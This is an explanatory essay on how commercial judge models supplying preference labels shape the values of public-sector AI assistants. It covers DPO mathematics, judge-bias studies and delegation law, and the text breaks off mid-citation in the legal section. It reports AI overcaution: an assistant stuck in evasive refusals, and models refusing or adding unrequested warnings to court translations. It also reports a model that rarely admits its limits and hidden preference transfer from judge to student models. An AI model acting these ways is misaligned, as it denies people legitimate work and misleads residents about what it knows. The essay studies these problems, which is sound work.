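# Whose values enter public AI when commercial models supply the preference labels

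## How preference labels shape what a public AI system says

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly on preference labels. A preference label records that one answer to a prompt is better than another, or gives a score from which developers can make such a record. People once wrote nearly all of these labels, but now a second language model, usually from a company, often writes them. This becomes a public matter when a public body, meaning an institution that acts under public law or with public money, offers the resulting assistant to residents. The labels encode someone's idea of a good answer, and the public body may have had no part in shaping it.

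Suppose a city runs an assistant on its website, and a resident whose benefit was just cut by the city asks whether to appeal. The model produces two drafts. The first is cautious: appeals take months, the tribunal can lower an award as well as raise it, and she should see an adviser before deciding. The second is encouraging: she has a right to appeal, filing costs nothing, the deadline is close, and she can send the form now and collect evidence later. Both drafts could be accurate. Choosing between them means weighing her time and risk against her chance of recovering money the city owes her. This is a contested question, on which informed people disagree because of their values and not only because of the facts. The preference label settles it with one bit, which records the chosen draft but usually not the reason for the choice.

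### From single labels to a changed model

Training uses thousands of preference labels. Each one changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) very slightly, making text like the preferred draft a little more likely and text like the rejected draft a little less likely. These changes mostly cancel out when the labels show no consistent preference. But if the labels keep favouring the draft that encourages an appeal, whether the case is about benefits, parking fines or school places, the changes add up, and the model may begin to encourage kinds of appeal that no labelled example mentioned.

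Developers have two main ways to train an assistant on preference labels. In the older one, they first use the labels to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces those that scored well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the labelled pairs of answers.

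A model can favour one side more strongly than its preference labels do. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up between 0% and 100% of the examples, then trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on each. On questions covered by the training, the models became more lopsided than their data, whether the last stage was DPO, reinforcement learning or imitation of example answers. On other questions, they moved in the same direction, but less. So if labels favour encouragement 70% of the time, an assistant trained on them could encourage users more often than that. The experiment used multiple-choice answers, though, and the exaggeration largely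 disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so it suggests a risk for free-text advice but doesn't measure how large that risk is.

### From human raters to judge models

The early method relied on hired raters, who compared answers using a rubric, a written instruction on what counts as a better answer. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that this typically took tens of thousands of human labels. Human labels also had slants. An earlier assistant from the same company, Anthropic, often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. Nobody intended this, but crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Raters might do the same with the benefit appeal, preferring "see an adviser" because it sounds safe.

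Bai and colleagues replaced part of this labour with a model. They wrote a "constitution" of around ten principles, an early example of a charter, which is a published list of principles for a model's answers to follow. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful prompts using a randomly chosen principle, and the researchers trained a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the researchers used these picks to train a reward model. The model supplied only the harmlessness labels. People still labelled helpfulness, so a person would probably still have judged the two appeal drafts. The researchers admitted that they chose the principles in "a fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and wanted a wider group to redevelop them and adapt them to the place of use.

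In 2023 Lee and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels and found that the two did about equally well on summaries and chat. The practical difference is price, and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data at equal spending instead. It estimated that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. At those rates $400 buys roughly 39,000 synthetic pairs for a helpfulness task, or 307 human ones. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at about $13,000, and for one of the three models it still fell short.

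That finding comes with two caveats. The price of human labels is an estimate from a single earlier crowdwork project, and the results were judged by another model, which may favor answers trained on a model's preferences. Two of the authors checked fifty comparisons per task and found that the model agreed with each of them roughly as often as they agreed with each other, which is some reassurance, though the sample is small. Neither caveat much changes a price gap of around a hundred to one, which explains much of why the practice spread.

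### Usual practice in 2025 and 2026

When a program can check a model's answers, as in mathematics, developers can train the model on the results. For other tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. Both the labels and the rubric scores now commonly come from a judge model, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. Labels, scores and critiques produced this way are called synthetic feedback. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the technique, explains that a judge model may see one answer at a time or several together, with the rubric written into its prompt. The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so careful developers ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdict changes.

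The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project led by a public research institute, describes a typical method. The model under training wrote four answers to each prompt. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model from OpenAI. It counts as a commercial judge, which here means any judge model made by a company, whether developers use it through a paid service or run it on public computers. For most prompts, it scored each answer from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The developers paired the best and worst answers for DPO, keeping a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap between the two scores was at least 2.

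In the appeal example, none of the recipe's six criteria specifies whether caution or encouragement serves the resident better. If the judge gives the encouraging draft an 8 and the cautious one a 6, the pair goes into training; if the scores are 7 and 6, the developers discard it. This is sensible quality control because it removes toss-ups. But on contested questions, it also keeps only the pairs that the judge scored far apart, and that gap comes from whatever OpenAI's training taught the model about useful advice. Individual quirks can average out among a few hundred human raters, but a single judge model applies the same leaning to every pair it scores.

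Large developers still pay for human labels, and many regard them as a commercial advantage. But models have also taken on more of the work, as developers now often have a model write a separate rubric for each prompt, sometimes from a reference answer. A company's model may therefore write the standard and then apply it. Much of the work with these rubrics assumes that they are about as informative as ones written by experts. *JudgmentBench* calls that an open question in professional fields where the reference answers are in dispute, and welfare advice seems to be one.

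### Where else a model's values come from

What an assistant says about benefit appeals depends on its pretraining text as well as its preference labels. The model learns from this text before any labelling, so if most of the pages about appeals come from advice charities, it may already lean towards recommending an appeal. Official leaflets might make it less likely to recommend one.

The next stage of training uses example answers, and there is direct evidence that these shape a model's stances. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, testing them repeatedly during training. The example answers set the models' stances early. Models trained on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks, tended to support whatever the question was about. Models trained on WildChat, a collection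 of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tended to stay neutral. The collections leaned the same way, with 67% of sampled Alpaca answers supportive and 72.3% of sampled WildChat answers neutral. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them politics. GPT-3.5's tendency to stay neutral seems to have passed to the new models through the example answers, without any preference labels.

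When Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on two popular sets of preference labels, the models' stances generally changed little further. The preferred and rejected answers in those sets differed mostly in length, tone and style, so the labels carried little information about values. On climate change, however, one DPO-like method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27. A more informative test used 9,453 prompts, each with one model-written answer in favour and one against. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly amplified stances the models already leaned towards, but moved them only part of the way towards stances they did not. Training through a reward model barely moved them, probably because that method penalises departures from the starting model.

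The two appeal drafts are much more like those constructed pairs than the usual ones, because each draft would have the resident do something different. Labels on such pairs can shift a model's values. One has to check each training set to find out how many such pairs it contains.

Companies deliberately combine these channels. Anthropic reports aligning its Claude models using synthetic documents that agree with its constitution, example answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning. It credits all three with reducing misaligned behaviour in its tests. Even a complete list of the preference labels used to train such a model would leave much of its character unexplained.

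The last two influences, system prompts and filters, act after training, and the public body can usually set them itself. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every conversation, and a filter blocks certain questions or answers. The British government's assistant draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK and declines questions outside it, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The assistant in Poland's citizen app, which runs on the Polish model PLLuM, goes further and is designed not to give opinions or judgement-based advice, according to the OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026). If a resident asks about an appeal, it should explain the procedure and nothing more. Such limits probably remove the bluntest forms of steering, but they don't determine the order of the facts. An answer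 that opens with the deadline will strike the resident differently from one that opens with the risk of losing money, even if both come word for word from the official guidance.

### Three routes into public AI

A public body can train its own model, as the Japanese project did. It then chooses the prompts, the rubric and the judge, and a company's norms enter where the public body decides to use that company's model. Training a model is expensive, and few cities will do it.

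A cheaper course is to download a model's weights and adapt them. The city can add its own example answers and labels, but later labels do not simply overwrite the maker's training. When Liu and colleagues gave models with a known political lean a final round of DPO on a balanced set, the lean stayed close to where it had been. Labels neutralised a strong lean only when a clear majority of them favoured the opposing side's answers. A second round of balanced example answers did neutralise the lean, which suggests that a city worried about an inherited lean should begin with the examples. It should also check who writes them. In the same study, small models trained on a larger model's output picked up its preferences even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. On that evidence, if a company's model drafts a few thousand harmless answers about filling in forms,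 those answers could also pass on the model's preferences.

The third route is to buy a finished service from a supplier, which here means a company that makes or sells the model, or one that makes the judge model. The City of Palo Alto's *Palo Alto Pilots New AI Chatbot Service Enhancing Public Information* (2025) announced an assistant powered by Citibot, a firm that sells to local governments. GOV.UK Chat is partly bought, since officials built the service around Anthropic's Claude models, which they reach through Amazon's Bedrock platform. In its pilots, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions on subjects including tax, benefits and visas. When a blog reader asked why the team had not hosted an open model, the lead product manager replied that they had tested some and chosen for accuracy within acceptable response times. Those are good reasons, and a blog reply is not a full account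 of a procurement, but they do not address whose idea of a good answer came with the model.

That question will get harder to leave aside as these services grow. Anthropic says another assistant it is helping to build for GOV.UK will "give tailored advice", beginning with employment. Such advice is closer to the resident's question than looking up a rule. Washenko (2026) reports in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that the US administration wants its new chatbot site, America.gov, to become the main portal for federal services. A buyer on this route can write the system prompt, choose the documents and add filters, but the labelling is finished before the contract starts.

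Once a public computing centre has downloaded a company's model, it can use the model without sending residents' questions, or draft answers to them, to the company. But the model's weights still result from the company's choices about text, examples and labels, wherever the model runs. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Swiss institutions behind the open model Apertus used Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba to score its training answers. Alibaba did not need to see any of those answers for the way it trained Qwen to affect the scores.

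Running a model locally also keeps the version fixed and lets other people repeat the work, which Banerjee and colleagues cite as a reason for using only downloadable models in their experiments. A city that keeps its judge model on its own machines can rewrite the rubric to say how the assistant should treat appeals, score the same two drafts again, and see whether the winner changes.

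## Measuring what the judge prefers and how much of it reaches the model

Rescoring two drafts under a new rubric shows a city how its judge model treats one question. To measure the judge's preferences and how much they affect the assistant, the city needs many such questions, people's choices to compare with the judge's, and a test of the assistant after training. A judge "prefers" a kind of answer only in the sense that it picks that kind more often than the alternative. The test after training is necessary because training can amplify a slight preference or almost remove it, depending on settings that engineers usually choose for reasons unrelated to values.

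### Comparing the judge with the public

The test questions should come from the public body's own work. A benefits office can find plenty in its appeals, complaints, call notes and chat logs. Published tests of political lean mostly cover national controversies such as the death penalty, and a judge model could show no lean on those but still consistently favour cautious answers when a tenant asks about reporting a landlord. For each question, staff prepare two accurate answers that differ in one value choice, like the two appeal drafts. A caseworker or lawyer should check both answers for accuracy, because if one is wrong, a preference for the correct one will look like a lean. The answers should also be similar in length and tone, because style can strongly affect a judge model's choice.

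A panel and the judge then compare the same pairs under the same rubric. The panel should represent the people the service is for. Staff are a poor substitute, and they disagree among themselves. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how two groups, neither made up of residents, rated values when Amsterdam was choosing them for its own benchmark of language models. An advisory board of internal experts rated inclusion highest out of ten values. The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered a similar survey put quality and factuality far ahead, and scored inclusion much lower than the experts had.

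The panel also has to be large enough. If the judge picks the encouraging answer in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even split. With 400 comparisons, the margin falls to about five points. Each subgroup needs just as many comparisons for the same precision, so a panel large enough for an overall figure may be far too small for a subgroup such as claimants who speak Turkish at home.

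For each group, the office should report how often the judge picked the answer that most of the group picked, and in which direction it missed. Misses split evenly between directions are noise, but if nearly all of them are towards caution, the judge is biased and that bias will accumulate in training.

The results need to be broken down by language, with native speakers comparing translated pairs. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, took 100 passages from criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences, and had five downloadable models translate and summarise them in four languages. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use similar models for this work, and refusals or unrequested warnings get in their way. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German.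 Google's Gemma 4 added warnings to 41.2% of translations into English and to between 20% and 23% of those into the other languages. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute the differences to uneven safety training across languages. A model that scores answers draws on the same training, so its judgments may also vary by language, though the figures above come from translation.

The office then repeats the judge's half of the test, changing one thing at a time:

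- **The order of the answers.** If many verdicts flip, the judge has no firm preference on those pairs, and the labels mostly record position.
- **The rubric.** The office might add a line telling the judge to favour answers that help residents use a right they have. If the lean moves, the office can control it through its own instructions. If it stays put, the lean probably comes from the judge's training.
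- **The judge.** A model from another company reads the same pairs under the same rubric.

Swapping the judge can change scores considerably, even on criteria that sound factual. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, used models from three companies to score the same 200 answers on each of several measures. Scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. On faithfulness to a source text, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was the strictest of the three on 90% of the answers. It marked answers that claimed a causal link as unfaithful unless the source stated the link outright, while Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference. Both readings of "faithful" are defensible, and the rubric didn't specify which one to use.

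### What a 60 to 40 preference becomes after training

Suppose that on pairs like the appeal drafts, the judge picks the encouraging answer 60% of the time. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each answer as having a hidden score and makes the better-scored answer more likely to win:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

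Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, P is the probability that the judge picks y₁, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good y is as an answer to x. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the given power. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, since adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Solving for the gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ln(P / (1 − P))

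where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 60 to 40 preference, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Training then looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from where it started. The developers subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a number β (beta) times a standard measure of how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's. The model that strikes the best balance has a known form:

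π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, which is the model before this round of training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β lets the reward move the trained model further from the reference model. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

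For two particular answers, the division by the total cancels out, leaving a rule about odds:

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp(gap/β)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(0.405/β), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the result when the model starts out giving the encouraging answer half the time or one time in five, if the two drafts are the only possible answers.

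| β | Odds multiplied by | Encouraging answer, starting from 50% | Encouraging answer, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 94% |

If the model starts from even odds, a β of 1 makes it reproduce the judge's own split, and a lower β exaggerates that split. At 0.1, a common default for DPO, a judge that chose caution four times in ten produces an assistant that hardly ever advises caution. An assistant that began by advising it 80% of the time ends up nearly as low. The judge's split is the same in all three rows. This is one way to get the exaggeration Liu and colleagues observed, but they also saw it when models simply imitated example answers, which this formula doesn't cover.

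### Why real training overshoots or falls short

The calculation assumes that the labels preserve the judge's 60 to 40 split, but common ways of building a training set lose it. A preference label records only which answer won. If a judge always gives the encouraging draft 7.2 and the cautious one 7.0, the label favours encouragement every time, even though the judge's preference is slight. When one kind of answer wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best-fitting reward gap, because a larger gap always fits slightly better.

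Keeping only the best and worst of several answers also amplifies the judge's preference, even if the judge is noisy. Suppose there are four answers to the appeal question, two encouraging and two cautious, and the judge's scores vary just enough to produce the 60 to 40 split on any single pair. The developers rank all four and keep only the top and bottom ones. If both are of the same kind, the pair carries no information about caution. Among the pairs with one of each, the encouraging answer wins about 68% of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.74 instead of 0.405. At β = 0.5, it would take the model from even odds to 82%, compared with 69% for the judge's ordinary pairwise choices. The gap grows with the same judge because the developers discard the middle of the ranking, where its preferences were weakest.

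Other features of training work in the opposite direction. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real runs stop well before that. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so a few hundred updates at a low rate may move the model only a fraction of the way. In DPO, each pair also changes the model less as the model's ranking of the two responses comes to match the label. With hard labels, training has no finite endpoint, so the length of the run and the learning rate largely determine how one-sided the assistant becomes.

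An office can therefore use the formula to see which settings are risky, but it has to test the trained model to find out what its assistant will say. It sets aside some contested questions before training, asks each one perhaps twenty times before training and again after, and has people sort the answers. The questions are repeated because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Wuhrmann and colleagues measured whether models over-reacted to a court text, and they attribute 27% of the variation to this kind of chance.

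A before-and-after comparison also can't show that the judge caused a change, because training shifts a model for many reasons, such as learning a format or settling into typical phrasing. A better test is to train a second copy from the same starting point on the same prompts, with labels from a different judge, and compare the two. An office that bought a finished service can only test the assistant as it stands.

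### What studies have found in judges and reward models

Evidence on reward models suggests that an office couldn't avoid a supplier's values just by writing all the labels itself. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) searches a reward model's entire vocabulary for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, then uses tools from psycholinguistics to identify the values they express. Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed consistently from ones built on Google's Gemma. The underlying models already showed this difference before any preference training, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both while controlling the source and amount of data. So two offices could use identical labels and still get reward models with different values if they started from different underlying models.

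That finding seems slightly at odds with older work on political lean. Samson and colleagues summarise studies from 2023 to 2025 in which chatbots tended to side with left-of-centre and green parties on voting-advice questionnaires, a lean that seemed to emerge during instruction training and not in pretraining. The two results may concern different things, since a general difference in values between two model families need not be partisan. According to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on political testing, Fulay and colleagues found in 2024 that training a reward model only to favour truthful statements tended to give it a modest left lean. If that still holds, a rubric that covers only accuracy can introduce a political lean.

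Most of this research studies what models write or studies reward models, and a chatbot's opinions are only indirect evidence of how it scores other people's answers. A model might argue for higher taxes when asked and still grade two opposing essays on tax fairly. The panel comparison is meant to test whether a model's opinions carry over into its scoring.

In the classic study of style, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judge models to rate answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and to give an overall verdict, without telling them how to weigh the five criteria. For all four judges, the style rating predicted the overall score almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. The researchers then altered one model's answers. Changing an important fact in each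 answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers sarcastically lowered it by 96%. Those judges are now two or more generations old, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the practical lesson still applies to the panel test. If the encouraging draft is warm and fluent and the cautious one reads like a leaflet, the office will learn little about appeals from the judge's choice.

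Whether judges favour their own writing is less clear. Earlier work often reported that they do, but Dalerci and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence of this when GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 scored answers that included their own. All three gave Mistral's answers the highest marks for factual correctness, and Mistral's model also ranked first in the benchmark's summarisation task, so its high scores for itself seem to reflect quality. The test included only 40 of each judge's own answers per measure, and every measure concerned accuracy or relevance. The result suggests that judges don't grossly favour their own writing in tasks like summarising, but detecting a preference for their own style of advice on contested questions would probably need a different test.

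### Preferences that pass through unrelated labels

The panel test assumes that a judge's lean shows up on questions about the same subject. Two experiments from 2026 found an exception. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues told a judge model to love an animal, then had it compare lists of numbers written by a neutral model. For each prompt they kept the highest- and lowest-scoring of five lists, and they trained the neutral model on those pairs. For cats and lions, the trained model became more likely to name the judge's animal as its favourite, although the lists contained nothing about animals. Reversing the labels had the opposite effect. For cats, the total effect was about eleven times as large with DPO as with imitation of the preferred lists, though the DPO runs could use three times as many examples. The effect for pandas was weaker.

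The judge and student in that experiment were copies of the same model, and the researchers scored the lists using the judge's internal probabilities rather than its written verdicts. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a different training method, in which small models generated nonsense words or numbers and learned from a judge's scores of them. The judge's preference reached the student in 17 of 48 set-ups. The shifts were small, about a 7% change in the relative odds of two animal names, and had little effect on which animals the students named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and in some cases these did change what the student wrote.

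The models in these experiments were small, and the researchers gave the judges their odd preferences on purpose, so the results don't show that a commercial judge is passing political opinions through answers about parking. But they do bear on whether a public body should use a judge from the same family as the model it is adapting. A city that adapts a Qwen model with labels from another Qwen model has more reason to worry about hidden transfer than the makers of Apertus, who used Qwen to score answers for a model of their own. The paired design described above can reveal this kind of influence, which reading the labels won't. The pairing is necessary because Kim and Choi found that the movement both copies shared was between 1.4 and 8.5 times as large as the part the judge's preference caused.

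### Tests built for public administration

A few public institutions have begun running their own tests of models' values. MÖVE, from the German federal printing company Bundesdruckerei, covers 39 models and includes a test based on Germany's constitution. Dalerci and colleagues took eight values from the constitution, including human dignity, equality, freedom and the rule of law. They asked each model for a talk-show statement on each value in five framings, and repeated this ten times. Two graders then classified the statements as for, neutral or against. One was a judge model, and the other was GottBERT, a smaller German language model that the team had trained on the reasons political parties gave for their election positions.

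No model came out as opposed to the constitution's values, but the two graders otherwise often disagreed. On a scale from 0 for entirely negative to 1 for entirely positive, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.964 with the judge model and 0.588 with GottBERT. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the judge in the Japanese project, scored 0.976 and 0.621. Small models tended to score lower than large ones with the judge model and higher with GottBERT, so officials who saw different sets of scores could draw opposite conclusions about model size. A statement that weighs arguments on both sides counts as neutral, so a lower score may reflect a more balanced text rather than a weaker commitment to the constitution. Dalerci and colleagues leave open whether the high scores reflect real alignment or just a tendency to sound positive.

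For MÖVE's other political test, reported in a shorter paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), Dalerci, Michael and colleagues asked models how 64 German parties had officially answered voting-advice questions in four federal elections. The best models got 67.1% of 4,788 positions right, while always guessing "agree" would have got 47.5%. Models from Europe did no better than American or Chinese ones, which undercuts the assumption that a European supplier's model will know more about European politics. The test measures knowledge rather than political lean, but misstating a party's position is a problem for a public information service whichever way the error goes.

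Amsterdam's benchmark of 31 models in Dutch includes a test of honesty, which the city defines as admitting when the model can't or shouldn't answer. Samson and colleagues wrote 530 prompts for it, including questions with false premises and questions that needed more recent information. GPT-5 tied for the top grade on factual knowledge but admitted its limits in only 14% of cases, the lowest rate of all the models, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that recent training may optimise for seeming helpful, which would reward a confident answer over an admission of doubt. That would be an effect of preference labels, but they didn't test the explanation, and they ran the models with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. For someone asking about a benefit deadline, such a model could be worse than one that knows less but admits its limits.

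The city left political lean out of this first version. The advisory board considered it important but less urgent than energy use, social bias and factuality. Yet some staff interviewed for the project wanted more political guidance on choosing models for sensitive work.

Political lean is already a purchasing criterion in the United States, where an executive order tells federal agencies to choose AI models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Frazier and Reddie (2026) point out in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* that agencies have no standard way to weigh the differences between models. The best-known attempt to measure those differences is Schaul's (2026) article for the Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Schaul asked six models more than two dozen policy questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and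 sorted the answers by hand by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the figures for the other five: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the remaining 93%.

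These numbers depend heavily on the instructions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a replication that matched the Post's result for GPT-5.5 under the original conditions and then relaxed them. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. Without any of the Post's instructions, it fell to 34%. Excluding questions built around fringe positions, such as whether America should conquer territory for its resources, brought it down to 15.8%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell to zero.

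Under stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers in that last version still showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side. The answers presented both sides and then favoured one. An assistant could do the same with the benefit appeal, mentioning both options while steering the resident towards one. An office has to decide in advance whether to count omissions or recommendations, because the two counts can differ by a factor of four or more.

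Other tests rank the models differently. The company Vetto ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro last of five models after conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which a simulated user applied pressure. The test is thinly documented, but a model could plausibly give balanced short answers and then give way when someone argues with it. Fortune (2025) reports that in Anthropic's own test from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, slightly behind models from Google and xAI and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%. None of these tests used questions from a benefits office. A supplier can truthfully cite whichever test suits its product, which is another reason for an office to run its own.

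### When one model grades another

Nearly all these tests use a model somewhere in the scoring, which can make their results circular. One master's thesis, for example, trained a small open model to answer residents' questions about Amsterdam's parking-permit rules more transparently. A model supplied the training feedback, using a rubric that covered explainability, completeness, source attribution, procedural clarity, accuracy and disclosure of limitations. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, then scored answers to 300 new questions on the same six criteria, and no person checked the scores. The model trained with feedback beat a version that had only imitated examples in 61% of cases, and did especially well on completeness and citing sources.

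The result shows that the assistant learned to write what language models score as transparent. The experiment can't show whether a resident applying for a permit would understand the rules any better. The assistant's accuracy score fell by 6.6%, mostly because it hedged too much. For instance, it told people that the rules might differ in their city just after giving the rules for their city. A rubric that rewards disclosing limitations will tend to encourage such sentences. The grader did register the loss of accuracy, but if both models had mistaken needless hedging for candour, nothing in the design would have exposed the error.

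Using a judge from a different company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Models from different companies learn from much the same text and sometimes from each other's output, so two judges that agree may have made the same mistake. The Decoder suggests this overlap in training as one reason Grok leans left despite its owner's intentions.

Having people score a sample of the same answers avoids relying only on models to judge models. Amsterdam did this for its honesty test and used a combination of three judge models because it matched human scores best. Schaul personally sorted the main set of answers and used an OpenAI model only to check repeat runs, after it had agreed with a reporter's sorting in 98% of cases. The replication relied on models for over a thousand answers, with spot checks by one person.

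Such checks are most convincing when the category is clear-cut. In the Swiss court study, three judge models almost always agreed on whether an answer was a refusal, with a kappa of about 0.98. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For added warnings, kappa was 0.75 to 0.80. The judges couldn't consistently score whether a translation had toned down the original, so Wuhrmann and colleagues dropped that measure. Judging whether an answer about an appeal is too cautious seems much closer to that last task than to spotting a refusal, so high agreement on refusals shouldn't count as validation for it.

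### Agreement with people on average

Many developers would reply that judge models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and that asking for more is unreasonable. There is good evidence for the first claim, including the small human check on Banerjee and colleagues' judge. In MÖVE, agreement between the three judge models ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Dalerci and colleagues note that people scoring similar tasks typically reach 0.4 to 0.7, and conclude that much of the disagreement comes from the task itself, which seems right for summaries of ministry documents.

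However, a judge can match this standard while always taking one side on contested questions. Suppose 90% of an office's test pairs are routine, and two panel members agree on those 80% of the time. The other 10% resemble the appeal drafts. Half the panel, perhaps people who have won appeals, prefer the encouraging answer nine times in ten, and the other half, perhaps people who lost money by appealing, prefer the cautious answer equally often. Two random panel members then agree on these pairs 50% of the time, so their overall agreement is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%.

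A judge could agree with people on 80% of the routine pairs and pick the encouraging answer in every contested one. On the contested pairs, it would agree with nine-tenths of one group's choices and one-tenth of the other's, which averages 50%. Its overall agreement with people would also be 77%, so by the usual standard it would be as good as a human rater, even though it sided with the same half of the public on every contested pair. Labels from human raters who disagreed this way would largely cancel out. An assistant trained on the judge's labels with a low β would almost never suggest caution.

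Averaging human preferences can also mislead. Frazier and Reddie, who propose scoring government models on how closely they reason like a representative panel, concede that on issues such as abortion and immigration the average is a position almost nobody holds. If an office trained its assistant to be halfway between the two groups on appeals, it would likewise satisfy neither the people who want to be told to file today nor those who want a warning about the risk.

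The office should therefore report the contested pairs separately and give each group's figure (90% and 10% in this example) next to the overall 77%. Once the panel has compared the pairs, this needs no new data, provided each group has enough people. Where the gap is wide, the office might rewrite the rubric, correct the judge's labels with a sample of human ones, or keep the judge and defend favoring one group's preferences.

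## Deciding whether a public body may leave norms to a supplier's model

An office that keeps its judge model and defends how that model treats appeals has made a choice, but more often an office inherits the supplier's choice. Whether that is lawful depends on what the system does. Public bodies may buy tools and take advice, but when a statute gives a city the power to decide who receives a hardship payment, the city generally can't pass that decision to a company unless the law allows it. Lawyers call a breach of this rule unlawful delegation. A related rule, against fettering, applies when a body keeps its power but restricts its own discretion, for instance by telling staff to apply a fixed policy whatever a claimant says.

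No court seems to have ruled on preference labels. The leading cases concern coal, scrap metal, cinemas and telephone charges, but their outcomes turn largely on three questions that a public body can also ask about an AI system:

1. Does the system only inform people, does it steer the officials who decide, or does it settle the outcome?
2. Is the norm built into it one that the public body was meant to set?
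3. Does an official keep the final say, and use it?

Courts have not adopted these as a single test, and their weight varies by country. Still, a system that only provides information will rarely raise a delegation problem, but one that settles claims by a norm the city was meant to set, without an official checking its decisions, probably will.

### Informing, steering and settling

The clearest violations occur when a private party's choice takes legal effect directly. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers and miners set working hours for the whole industry and minimum wages for their districts. Mine owners who refused to take part faced a prohibitive tax, so the rules were compulsory in practice. Justice Sutherland objected that this was "not even delegation to an official or an official body, presumptively disinterested"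 (quoted in *A modest revision of accepted wisdom*, 2017).

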